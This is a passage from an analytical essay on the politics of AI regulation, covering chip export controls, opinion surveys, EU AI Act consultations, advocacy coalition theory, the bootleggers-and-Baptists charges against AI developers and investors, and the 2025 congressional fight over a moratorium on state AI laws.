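Since the two sides profess the same goal, their disagreement must lie in another step. They may disagree about what China will do without American chips. The controls work if Chinese companies would simply have weaker models, but if those companies would develop good chips of their own, the United States would lose both the sales and the influence that comes from having others build on its technology. In the formula, supporters of sales put *t* lower and *c* higher.

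Policy positions also depend on forecasts about timing. Someone who expects decisive AI systems within a few years could think that delaying China by two years would settle the contest. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades has more reason to care whose chips the world uses in the long run. The slogan "Beat China" leaves out both the timing and the likely Chinese response, so it fits either policy.

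A slogan can also affect which policies people consider. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) traces the idea of an AI Cold War to matches of Go, a board game of great cultural importance in China. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat two of the world's best players. China published a national AI plan two months after the second match, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment". By 2018 Wired was writing of an "AI Cold War", and in 2021 a commission set up by Congress drew on the same comparison. According to Boine, this framing made export controls seem natural and international cooperation on safety seem naive.

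She points out that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States, and that Canada had published its own AI strategy a few months earlier. She thinks American attempts at containment probably hastened China's drive for self-reliance. But her evidence is only a sequence of events, and officials might have restricted chips for military reasons without any analogy to Sputnik. The race framing doesn't determine the policy either, since people who want to sell chips to China also talk about winning the race.

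People with opposite motives defend open model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run or modify the model. Justen explains that accelerationists suspect established companies of using talk of safety to obtain rules that would squeeze out start-ups and open-source developers. Accelerationists want faster progress from more builders, so they think a restriction would do a lot of harm and would be unlikely to work as advertised.

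A critic of corporate power could oppose the same restriction even if she would welcome slower AI development. She would worry that closed models leave a few companies in control and prevent outside researchers from examining what those companies have built. The restriction would worsen a present harm, so *h* in the formula would be negative. Suppose she puts *p* at 1.5 percent and keeps the other illustrative numbers. With *h* = 0 the total is 1.5 and she supports the restriction, but with *h* = −1 it is 0.5 and she opposes it.

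Her agreement with the accelerationist could therefore end if the government found a way to restrict dangerous models without helping the largest companies. She might then support the restrictions, while he would still object to the delay.

### Risk, trust and party in public opinion

Surveys give some idea of which of these judgements matter to the public. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, then showed each person pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they favoured innovation or safety, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Varying these features at random let them estimate how much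 each affected people's choices.

Respondents in all seven countries supported regulation. They preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gaps on who should regulate and at what level. In China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to support regulation and put more weight on safety, as the formula predicts. But trust in government made no significant difference to support for regulation.

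*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that trust did matter in an earlier, nationally representative American survey from 2023. Perceived risk and trust in government both predicted support for slowing AI development and banning advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support these measures.

The difference may come from how the questions were worded. People can agree that AI "requires regulation" without thinking about who would regulate it, but a government would obviously have to enforce a ban. The surveys also covered different countries and years, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

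Lundgren and Tallberg found signs that people judge regulators case by case. Brazilians slightly preferred letting technology companies regulate themselves. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that people turn to other regulators when the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. Across all countries, respondents preferred governments to companies for overseeing AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. One person may well assign a different *t* to each use of AI.

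The evidence on politics is more mixed. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, left–right ideology predicted neither support for regulation nor the kind of regulation people preferred. Party may still matter in the United States, because the analysis pooled seven countries, and "left" and "right" mean different things in each. Americans who place themselves on the right may also agree with either Bannon or Andreessen, and an average would hide that disagreement.

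Other surveys do find political differences. *Support for AI Development* (2024) tracked American opinion daily and found that Republican support for developing AI rose above Democratic support. The researchers could only speculate about why. Republicans may have liked the technology's commercial success, or Democrats may have disliked its association with Musk. People may also see more to gain from new technology when their own party is about to take power, as the Republican Party was that November. The researchers warned that AI might become as politicised as climate science.

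*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that members of the public with more right-wing views were less likely to want governments to regulate now, though the question covered only AI that could have experiences of its own. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli's *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate.

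Even so, the Republican public is not accelerationist. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) includes a group of 1,477 Americans who on average rated Republicans 5.4 out of 7 and Democrats 2.45. About 41 percent of them agreed with an immediate, temporary ban on developing, training and using powerful AI systems. On a scale from 1 (strong focus on safety) to 7 (strong focus on innovation), the group averaged 3.14, slightly on the side of safety. This suggests that the Tech Right had not persuaded its own party's supporters, though the figures don't measure the gap between the parties.

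Politicians and donors are also divided within each party. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, the political scientist Saunders (2026) puts Warren and Sanders on one side of the Democratic split and the investor Reid Hoffman on the other. Among Republicans, he puts Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley against Sacks and Vice President JD Vance. He describes this as a division among elites, noting that voters in Pew Research Center polling had ranked AI well below inflation, immigration and health care as a priority. The November 2026 midterm exit poll points to greater interest, though its question was different.

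### Responses to the EU's AI Act

Organisations that lobby on AI usually have to give their reasons in writing, so their submissions show more of the steps between forecast and policy than a survey does. *The Stories We Govern By* summarises a study by Bakiner (2023) of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act. The respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, politics and law. They also disagreed about how far law can or should guide technology, and how far it should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Different kinds of organisation framed their concerns differently, and many disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules.

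So the disagreement began well before anyone considered a particular clause of the Act. The question of whether law can guide technology is close to *t*, and an organisation that doubts that it can has little reason to support any rule, whatever it thinks of the dangers.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) measures a similar pattern in 505 submissions to a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, before it drafted the AI Act. On a scale from 1 to 5, businesses' average concern about AI was 3.92, against 4.60 for non-governmental organisations. Businesses also rated mandatory requirements as less important, at 4.18 against 4.72. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation emphasised concerns more than opportunities. PICUM, which defends undocumented migrants, was worried about the use of AI in policing and immigration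 control.

Even businesses rated mandatory requirements closer to "very important", the top of the scale, than to the middle, and Tallberg and colleagues conclude that every type of organisation supported some binding rules. Less worried organisations also wanted less regulation. The gap between businesses and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Companies there may have had more to lose from strict rules or known the technology better.

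These averages conceal a lot of overlap. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, grouped submissions to the same consultation by the beliefs they expressed, and the groups cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Businesses can be less worried on average even though many of them agree with many campaigners. Knowing that a submission came from a company is a useful clue to its position, but the beliefs it expresses about AI and about law provide further information.

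### Whether the position comes first

All of this assumes that people reason from forecast to policy. They may instead take a position because of their party, their employer or their dislike of the other side, and then adopt whatever forecast supports it. Justen reflects this suspicion when he suggests asking which policy someone is using the phrase "beat China" to sell.

There is some evidence for this objection. News about AI reached both Republicans and Democrats in 2024, yet Republican support for developing it rose relative to Democratic support. News alone doesn't easily explain why the two groups' views diverged just before a change of administration. The EU submissions are open to the same objection, because an organisation writing to legislators has a clear incentive to select premises that lead to the law it wants.

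There is also evidence that the forecast comes first. Yudkowsky turned against building superhuman AI only after he changed his mind about its dangers, and Karnofsky's foundation made those dangers a priority only after Karnofsky changed his. Neither man had an obvious political side to please, though both are unusual in having spent years on the subject. Bullock and colleagues report that Heinrich and Witko (2024), studying a wider public, found that presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

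Most of the surveys cannot show which way the causation runs. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals but not people's fears, so perceived risk could increase support for regulation, or the reverse. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has the same problem. It surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make experts worry, or worried experts may be more likely to learn them.

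Researchers could test the two accounts by giving randomly chosen people credible evidence that makes catastrophe seem more or less likely, without mentioning any party or policy. If people reason from forecasts, those who trust the government should change their position on regulation, while those who distrust it should change theirs much less. If people start from a policy position, they should either reject the evidence or accept it and find a new reason for the same policy.

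The reverse experiment would tell people that their party supports or opposes a rule, give them no information about AI, and then ask how dangerous AI is. A change in their answers would be good evidence that forecasts follow positions. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* provides a partial model. It told some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones, to test whether people discount unwelcome information about the party they support, which psychologists call group-protective cognition. The same design would work with forecasts in place of campaign tricks.

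Experiments of this kind last minutes, while people form political loyalties over years, so it would help to interview the same people repeatedly and see which changes first, their estimate of the danger or their view of the law. A simpler test is to watch what people do when one of their reasons fails. An opponent of chip controls who argues that they will only speed up China's chip industry should reconsider if that industry stalls. If he switches to another argument for selling chips, the first one was probably not the basis of his position.

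Political scientists, including Saunders, have had a version of this argument about voters for decades. On one account, American party leaders took opposing positions on race after 1964 and voters followed them. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argued in 1998 that much of the change instead came from voters moving to the party that already matched their views as the parties' positions became clearer. Saunders expects AI to divide voters the same way. His prediction can be tested because both parties are still divided over AI, so voters have no single party line to copy. Researchers could record voters' forecasts before the parties settle on positions, then check later whether those forecasts predicted which party people chose or whether people revised them to match the party they already had.

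## What makes a group a coalition, and whether belief or interest holds it together

People who want to change AI law before the parties take sides need allies. Political scientists often use the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, to explain how such people find and keep allies. An advocacy coalition consists of people from different organisations who share basic beliefs about a policy and coordinate over time. Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, distinguish weak coordination, in which allies exchange information or adjust their own plans to suit a common goal, from strong coordination, in which they make plans together and carry them out.

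Coalitions form within a policy subsystem, the set of people and institutions that regularly deal with one policy area. Older theories focused on legislative committees, agencies and the interest groups around them. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith included anyone who tries to influence the area, and Gabehart and Weible (2023), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework*, consider this breadth the framework's main strength. A state senator, a newsletter writer and a foundation can belong to the same coalition. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also advised studying a policy area for ten years or more, because the results of a policy and people's reactions to it take time to appear. AI has been a major political issue only since late 2022, so any verdict on its coalitions is provisional.

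### What allies will trade away

The framework sorts beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general values that apply to every subject, such as how far to trust markets. Policy core beliefs are about how serious the main problem in one policy area is, what causes it and what general kind of remedy it needs. Secondary aspects are details, such as the size of a fine. The examples below are only illustrations, since people within each camp differ.

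| Tier | Catastrophic-risk example | Accelerationist example | How readily people give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | We owe a great deal to future generations | Markets and technology drive human progress | Almost never |
| Policy core | Developers of the most capable models need binding outside oversight | Most new AI rules do more harm than good | Seldom |
| Secondary aspects | Outside auditors should check safety plans every year | A federal block on state AI laws should last three years | Fairly readily, in a bargain |

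A campaigner who gives up her demand for annual audits can still believe she was right about the danger and look for another way to reduce it. If she gives up the claim that developers need binding oversight, she loses her reason for campaigning, and her allies lose their reason for working with her. The framework therefore predicted that people would surrender secondary aspects before they admitted any weakness in the policy core, and that allies would agree more about the core than about the details.

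The California bills fit this expectation. Supporters of the vetoed SB 1047 accepted SB 53, which dropped the mandatory audits but kept the principle that developers must answer to the public for catastrophic risks. But the veto left them little choice, so their acceptance is weak evidence for the theory.

Trades are easiest when one side's main concern is a detail to the other. Industry groups want the FRONTIER Act to create a single national rulebook. An advocate who mainly wants tests of the most dangerous models might regard state powers as a detail and accept a ceiling on state laws in return for stricter federal tests. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, would see that bargain as a defeat. The tiers can therefore help predict which allies a compromise will divide.

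This way of explaining bargains can become circular. A researcher who sees a group abandon a demand can decide afterwards that the demand was secondary. To test the theory, she has to assign beliefs to tiers before the bargaining starts. But Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, acknowledge that the boundaries between tiers are hard to draw. Weible and Nohrstedt also report that some studies found stable coalitions while others found members defecting.

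The framework allows for interests as well as beliefs. One of its hypotheses is that leaders of groups that serve a cause have less freedom to change their positions than leaders of groups that seek material benefits. An AI company's shareholders mostly want returns, so its executives can drop a policy position when it stops being useful. A campaign's leaders have less room to do so because its donors and volunteers joined to support that position.

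### Groups that resemble coalitions

In the 1990s the Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer, who studied arguments over acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands, proposed the idea of a discourse coalition. Its members use the same storyline, a short account of a problem that people with different knowledge and motives can all repeat. They need not share basic beliefs or ever meet. "Beat China" is one such storyline.

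Peter Haas, an American political scientist, described a different kind of group, the epistemic community. It is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Haas studied the scientists who helped Mediterranean governments agree on controlling pollution. Such experts have influence because officials accept that they know the subject. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists who warn of catastrophe have the expertise and a common goal. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are experts too, and they disagree with those scientists about both the likely course of AI and what counts as evidence for it, so officials who consult AI experts will hear conflicting views.

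A political party seeks office and has to take positions on almost everything, while an advocacy coalition focuses on one policy area and can include members of rival parties. Cross-party coalitions on AI have been possible in the United States partly because early policymaking there looked bipartisan, as *How New Issues Become Polarized* notes.

Members of what Justen calls a social "tribe" share core beliefs and a feeling of camaraderie. They may read the same blogs and attend the same parties without lobbying for anything. Members of a coalition must coordinate their political work but don't need to enjoy each other's company.

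An alliance formed for one vote may coordinate closely, as opponents of the federal block on state AI laws did in 2025, and dissolve once the vote is over. Members of an advocacy coalition would still work together on the next dispute, when they no longer had the same measure to oppose.

### When a policy area is new

Sabatier's theory works best where people have argued over a subject for years. Ingold and colleagues recognise a new policy area by three signs: the issue has only recently reached the political agenda, governments have adopted few or no policies on it, and it isn't clear which level of government should deal with it. People in such an area are still working out their own views and may not know anyone else's. The researchers therefore expected loose "coalitions of convenience", whose members agree on measures for unrelated reasons or just share an opponent.

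They tested this in Switzerland by surveying organisations involved in three subjects: fracking in one canton, food waste, and antimicrobial resistance, which makes infections harder to treat. They asked each organisation which goals it put first, such as environmental protection or competitive markets, and which specific measures it supported. They also asked which other organisations it coordinated with closely. They then grouped the organisations twice, once by goals and once by measures, and checked whether the groups matched.

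In the fracking survey of 22 organisations, the groups defined by goals differed from those defined by policy measures. Six green groups and left-leaning parties had distinctive goals, but on measures they belonged to a large majority that wanted restrictions. Four other organisations stood apart by opposing a ban. Agreement also did not reliably determine who worked together. On antimicrobial resistance, five farming, meat, pharmacy and veterinary organisations opposed the measures that would have used financial incentives, yet they reported 24 percent of the possible ties with the majority, whose members reported only 16 percent of the possible ties with each other.

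The five organisations reported seven of the twenty possible ties among themselves, or 35 percent, so one or two different answers would have changed the figure noticeably. Switzerland also has a tradition of political compromise, and Ingold and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to team up with the like-minded where politics were adversarial. American AI politics may therefore form opposing camps faster than Swiss food-waste policy did.

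American AI policy is partly new by their three signs. The states have already made plenty of policy for people to argue about, but the fight over preemption is largely about which level of government should be in charge.

The area was much less organised a few years ago. From October 2021 to January 2022, the White House invited comments on biometric technologies, which include facial recognition. Stewart, Mullins and Greitens examined all 130 replies in *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics*. About a third came from public-facing non-profits, a fifth from companies and slightly more than a fifth from academics. Only one was a joint comment, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Consumer Federation of America. Allies can agree on their arguments and still write separately, but one joint comment in 130 suggests that few lasting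 alliances existed before ChatGPT.

German politicians and officials had yet to agree on what kind of problem AI was. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, coded 6,421 statements from parliament, newspapers and a government consultation, mostly made between 2017 and 2019. Most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation, then added their own speciality. In the newspapers, the health ministry spoke of AI only as health policy and the transport ministry only as transport policy. In parliament, the Greens connected it with the environment and the radical-right AfD with crime. Lemke and colleagues were not looking for coalitions, but their results help to explain why coalitions form slowly, since people find it hard to organise around a problem before they agree what it is.

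### Coalitions in American and Chinese AI policy

Researchers who applied the framework to AI policy under Joe Biden found two coalitions: "innovation regulationists", who took a libertarian view and wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. In their account, the innovation regulationists used their resources more effectively, which helps explain why the United States adopted few binding rules.

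However, Congress passes few major laws on any subject, so the lack of an AI law would not be surprising even if both coalitions had been equally strong. Dividing everyone into two coalitions also groups together all who want stricter controls, regardless of their reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru would presumably be allies, despite their opposing views of extinction risk.

The number of coalitions also depends on the subject. *The United States, China and Strategic Technologies* applies the same framework to the Biden-era foreign policy debate and identifies three. One group wanted to keep cooperating with China, another wanted to use technology as a weapon in great-power competition, and the third wanted to cut selected ties and reduce reliance on Chinese suppliers. Both schemes can be right, because a person may have different allies on domestic rules than on China. For example,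 AI safety advocates who support limits on chip exports side with national security hawks who may have no interest in California's safety rules.

*The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025), a conference paper that used news reports from 2013 to 2023, concludes that companies and other non-governmental participants were important in shaping China's 2017 national AI plan, which focused on the domestic economy. As central and local governments became more active, the dominant coalition changed its core belief about what AI was for. It had wanted to use AI to modernise Chinese industry, but came to want China to lead the global governance of AI in order to compete with the United States.

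That is a large change for a policy core, which should be the stable part of a coalition's beliefs. It need not mean that anyone changed their mind, since officials may have displaced company executives as the leading members. The study's method, discourse network analysis, also makes beliefs hard to establish. It links people who make the same claims in public, so it detects Hajer's kind of coalition more easily than Sabatier's. Chinese news media operate under state control, and a company may repeat the government's aims there out of prudence.

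### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can also repeat a moral argument because doing so is profitable. The economist Bruce Yandle built a theory of regulation on that possibility. In 1976 he took a government job reviewing proposed federal regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983 that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that companies didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some worried he would succeed in removing them.

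He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because legal sellers have to close. Politicians can accept help from the bootleggers while defending the law with the Baptists' arguments, and regulators like a rule that is easy to administer.

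Yandle developed the model in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its purpose. They would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they want to limit competition, not consumption. His main example was a 1977 American law that required expensive pollution-removing equipment, called scrubbers, at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Environmental groups welcomed the law. Producers of dirty eastern coal did too, because it removed much of the advantage of burning cleaner western coal. Yandle thought that stricter standards for newcomers and exemptions for existing firms were signs of this kind of arrangement.

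Bootleggers and Baptists are not an advocacy coalition, because they share no core beliefs and the law can pass without their ever speaking to each other. A researcher who looks only for groups with common beliefs could therefore miss one of the groups supporting a law. Belief still matters in Yandle's model, however. He argued that politicians needed both moral appeals and campaign contributions to produce lasting regulation of this kind.

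### The charge against developers who warn of catastrophe

Marc Andreessen brought the model into the AI debate in June 2023 with a section on "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" in *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He explained on a podcast that the Baptists sincerely believe in a social danger, while the bootleggers expect to get rich from the restrictions (Fortune, 2023). He called the leaders of large AI companies bootleggers, arguing that they stood to gain from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source developers (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He proposed letting companies of every size build AI freely and putting no barriers in the way of open-source AI (The Decoder).

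Anthropic faces a more personal version of the charge. According to the Substack post *Taxi Driver*, an investor named Baker claims that the company would like to be the only one on earth. He contrasts its view that AI is "too dangerous to distribute" with his own that AI is "too dangerous to centralize". *Taxi Driver* argues that this contrast is too stark, because the United States treats firearms as both. Governments restrict who may own certain weapons without giving one company all of them.

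The same post quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objecting to people who equate regulation with the concentration of power and with regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. Developers can point out that the California bills lacked the usual signs of capture. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both therefore treat incumbents more strictly than newcomers, which is the opposite of the scrubber law. Some worry remains, because a growing start-up takes on new duties when it crosses a threshold. The argument also doesn't apply to licensing, which could require every developer of a powerful model to satisfy an agency that the largest companies know best.

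Members of the catastrophic-risk camp who sell nothing have a stronger reply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a worldwide halt, which in Yandle's terms would be a ban on drinking, and no bootlegger would ask for that. Andreessen answered that people who earn a salary or receive grants for raising alarm about AI are also bootleggers. They do have an interest in the alarm continuing, but almost everyone who works for a cause has a similar interest, including the staff of organisations that campaign against regulation. The danger could be real even if the people warning about it, or the companies that benefit from regulation, profit from the warnings.

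### The charge against investors who warn of overregulation

Coalitions for lighter rules can include bootleggers too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who worked in several administrations, applies Yandle's model to deregulation and finds the pattern universal, although different moral arguments win under different administrations. In the AI debate, the sincere believers think that growth saves lives or that small firms deserve a fair chance, while the bootleggers are investors in companies that would have to comply with the rules.

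The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, which comes from the present-harms camp, describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" that portrays AI regulation as needless bureaucracy. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch campaign group SOMO, documents an earlier European case in which Google warned that the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, might block tools that European businesses needed to recover from the pandemic. Similar warnings came from groups that appeared to speak for others, such as a Slovak innovation alliance whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, and a coalition for small firms' digital advertising that had grown out of a network with the same companies as members. In this case, small businesses had the role of the Baptists.

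Andreessen is open to the charge himself. Mitchell points out that he was a major backer of Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families have sued because they believe its product contributed to their teenagers' suicides, and that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped fund a super PAC that opposes strict AI safeguards. These facts establish a motive, but they don't show that the super PAC opposed laws to protect children, which would be a more serious charge.

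Investors reply that their interest is public and coincides with everyone else's. A venture capital firm makes much of its money from new companies, so it gains when newcomers can challenge established ones, and consumers gain from the competition. Small firms do tend to find compliance harder, as Matt Schruers argued. Andreessen could also say that he invests in AI because he believes in it, and that his critics reverse cause and effect. Anthropic's founders can say the same about starting their company. People often choose work and investments that match their beliefs, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether belief or interest has more influence on the positions they take.

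### Does the actor back rules that cost it something?

An actor that supports a costly rule is more likely to believe its own argument, but only if the rule leaves it worse off compared with its rivals. In another of Yandle's cases, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl. The same protection kept loggers out of more than five million acres of federal forest, lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly earnings rose by 81 percent. The rules cost Weyerhaeuser money, but they cost its competitors more.

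Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for a federal agency does badly on this test. Licences would have burdened OpenAI, but they would have burdened a start-up without a legal department more, so both a sincere person and a bootlegger would have supported them. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have burdened it and spared small start-ups, arguing that Congress should act instead. By 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, had given millions to organisations opposing pro-regulation politicians, according to the student newspaper The Oxford Blue. The donations were Brockman's and not necessarily company policy, and OpenAI later agreed to accept some form of outside evaluators. Still, in asking for regulation and later opposing a specific bill, OpenAI has followed its interests at least as closely as its stated beliefs.

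Anthropic's record is better evidence of belief, but it is not decisive. The company asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53, which also imposes duties on Anthropic but mostly requires practices the company already followed, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The endorsement therefore required little sacrifice, and it suited a company that advertises its caution. Supporting limits on chip exports to China requires even less, because the limits handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Support for a rule that slowed Anthropic more than OpenAI or Google would be stronger evidence.

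Elon Musk also supported SB 1047, which would have covered his company xAI. At the time, xAI was trying to catch up with the companies the bill would have slowed. Two years later, xAI sued over Colorado's AI law.

The test applies to Andreessen too. His firm had reportedly bought shares in OpenAI a few weeks before he published his essay. If he was right that regulation would create a cartel, opposing it worked against the value of those shares. But Andreessen Horowitz also owned stakes in many start-ups that would gain from open competition, so his position probably cost him nothing overall. He would pass the test more clearly if he backed a law that made companies such as Character.AI liable when their chatbots harm children.

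Neither the developers nor the investors pass the test convincingly. They may still be sincere, since people can believe what also profits them, but their interests are a better guide than their beliefs to which clauses they will support. Belief better explains the positions of campaigners, as Yudkowsky's change of mind about building superhuman AI suggests.

### The normal-technology view, and AI safety plus AI ethics

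Narayanan, Kapoor and those who agree with them have something like a shared policy core: AI spreads slowly, its harms are mostly familiar, and existing institutions can handle them. But they do not coordinate much, and Justen found no organised effort to promote their view, so they are not an advocacy coalition. Their view more closely resembles a storyline in Hajer's sense. A trade association could use the phrase "normal technology" to oppose licensing, and a present-harms campaigner could use it to argue that legislators spend too much time on extinction, without either adopting Narayanan and Kapoor's programme. If supporters set up an organisation to promote that programme, they could become a coalition.

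AI safety and AI ethics are harder to classify, because the two camps have worked together and some people have tried to make the partnership last. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement" between people who worry about AI's near-term effects and people who worry about its long-term effects. The term is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's, for agreement on what to do despite disagreement about why. The paper suggested cooperating on research into how governments make AI policy, on better norms among AI researchers, and on protecting public debate. It also cited the Future of Life Institute as part of earlier joint work by people from both sides.

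This would be close to the reverse of an advocacy coalition, whose members agree on the policy core and argue about details. The two AI camps can agree on details, such as protection for whistleblowers, but disagree on policy core questions about which harms are most serious and who causes them. The disagreement has sharpened since 2021, with the TESCREAL critique by Gebru and Torres and the backlash against the 2023 statement on extinction. The best argument for counting the camps as one coalition is that many members of both believe AI companies need binding outside oversight. But that shared belief is thin, and people who hold it can want oversight of quite different things.

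For now the safety and ethics camps are a coalition of convenience, like those that Ingold and colleagues expected to find in new policy areas. Such partnerships can still produce laws, such as SB 53, which combined measures that appealed to different camps. A split would most likely be over priorities, for example if a new agency had enough staff to inspect either hiring software or frontier models but not both. The two camps could reasonably be reclassified as a single coalition if each began to defend the other's rules when its own were not at stake. A safety group would have to campaign for New York's bias audits of hiring software, or an ethics group for stricter tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

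## Unlikely allies: the fight over state AI laws

The members of the alliance against a federal block on state AI laws agree on little else. In 2025 they twice kept such a block out of bills that Congress was about to pass. They have had less success against the president, who can act without Congress, and they have not yet gotten a federal law of their own passed.

### The moratorium of 2025

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The next year, House Republicans put a ten-year version into Trump's tax and spending bill. It covered new state laws on AI models and automated decision-making, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI moratorium dies on the vine* (2025).

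Few people noticed the moratorium at first. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer that she first heard of the moratorium in late June or early July. Her legislature had just passed AI-related protections for children and would not meet again for two years.

Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that this backfired. Opponents warned that state AI regulation would put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk, not only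 the $500 million of new money. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators objected to that risk, and some thought their states already had valuable AI rules.

On 29 June Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican opponent, agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years. States could keep laws on subjects such as child safety and artists' voices if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) argued that this wording would make it easier for companies to evade accountability. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the provision "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post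 (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Steve Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. She abandoned the deal within a day and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

The 99–1 vote for that amendment exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz himself voted for the amendment once he had lost. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against it, was opposing every amendment on principle, according to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a LessWrong post by a writer worried about catastrophic risk. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so the amendment needed only four Republican votes if the Democrats stayed united. Besides Blackburn, Transformer names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as Republican rebels.

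### Who took each side, and why

The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and organisations from the Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side. AP adds that some technology companies opposed the moratorium too. The reasons people gave in 2025 varied widely:

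| Who | Side | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene, a populist conservative | Against | Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years | AP |
| Republican governors | Against | States need their powers to protect their citizens | Transformer |
| Cantwell | Against | States can fight robocalls and deepfakes | Axios |
| Economic Security Project, a progressive group | Against | Companies would get a decade without rules, whatever the risks | Axios |
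| Child-safety and consumer groups | Against | Tennessee would lose protections for children, even under the compromise | Axios |
| Alliance for Secure AI, which warns of catastrophic risk | Against | AI does harm now and may threaten humanity later | Transformer |
| Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary | For | Companies must build technology for the military and industry without interference | AP |
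| Venture capitalists and technology companies | For | Differing state rules would confuse innovators | AP |
| American Edge Project, which Meta backs | For | Red tape would bury American innovation, and China would benefit | Axios |
| Ryan Fournier, chairman of Students for Trump | For | California and New York would hand the future to China | AP |

The supporters also had different objections. Fournier objected to Democratic states in particular, while the trade groups objected to differences among state laws. But most of their arguments were about the cost of fifty sets of rules. CCIA, the trade group that Matt Schruers heads, later estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

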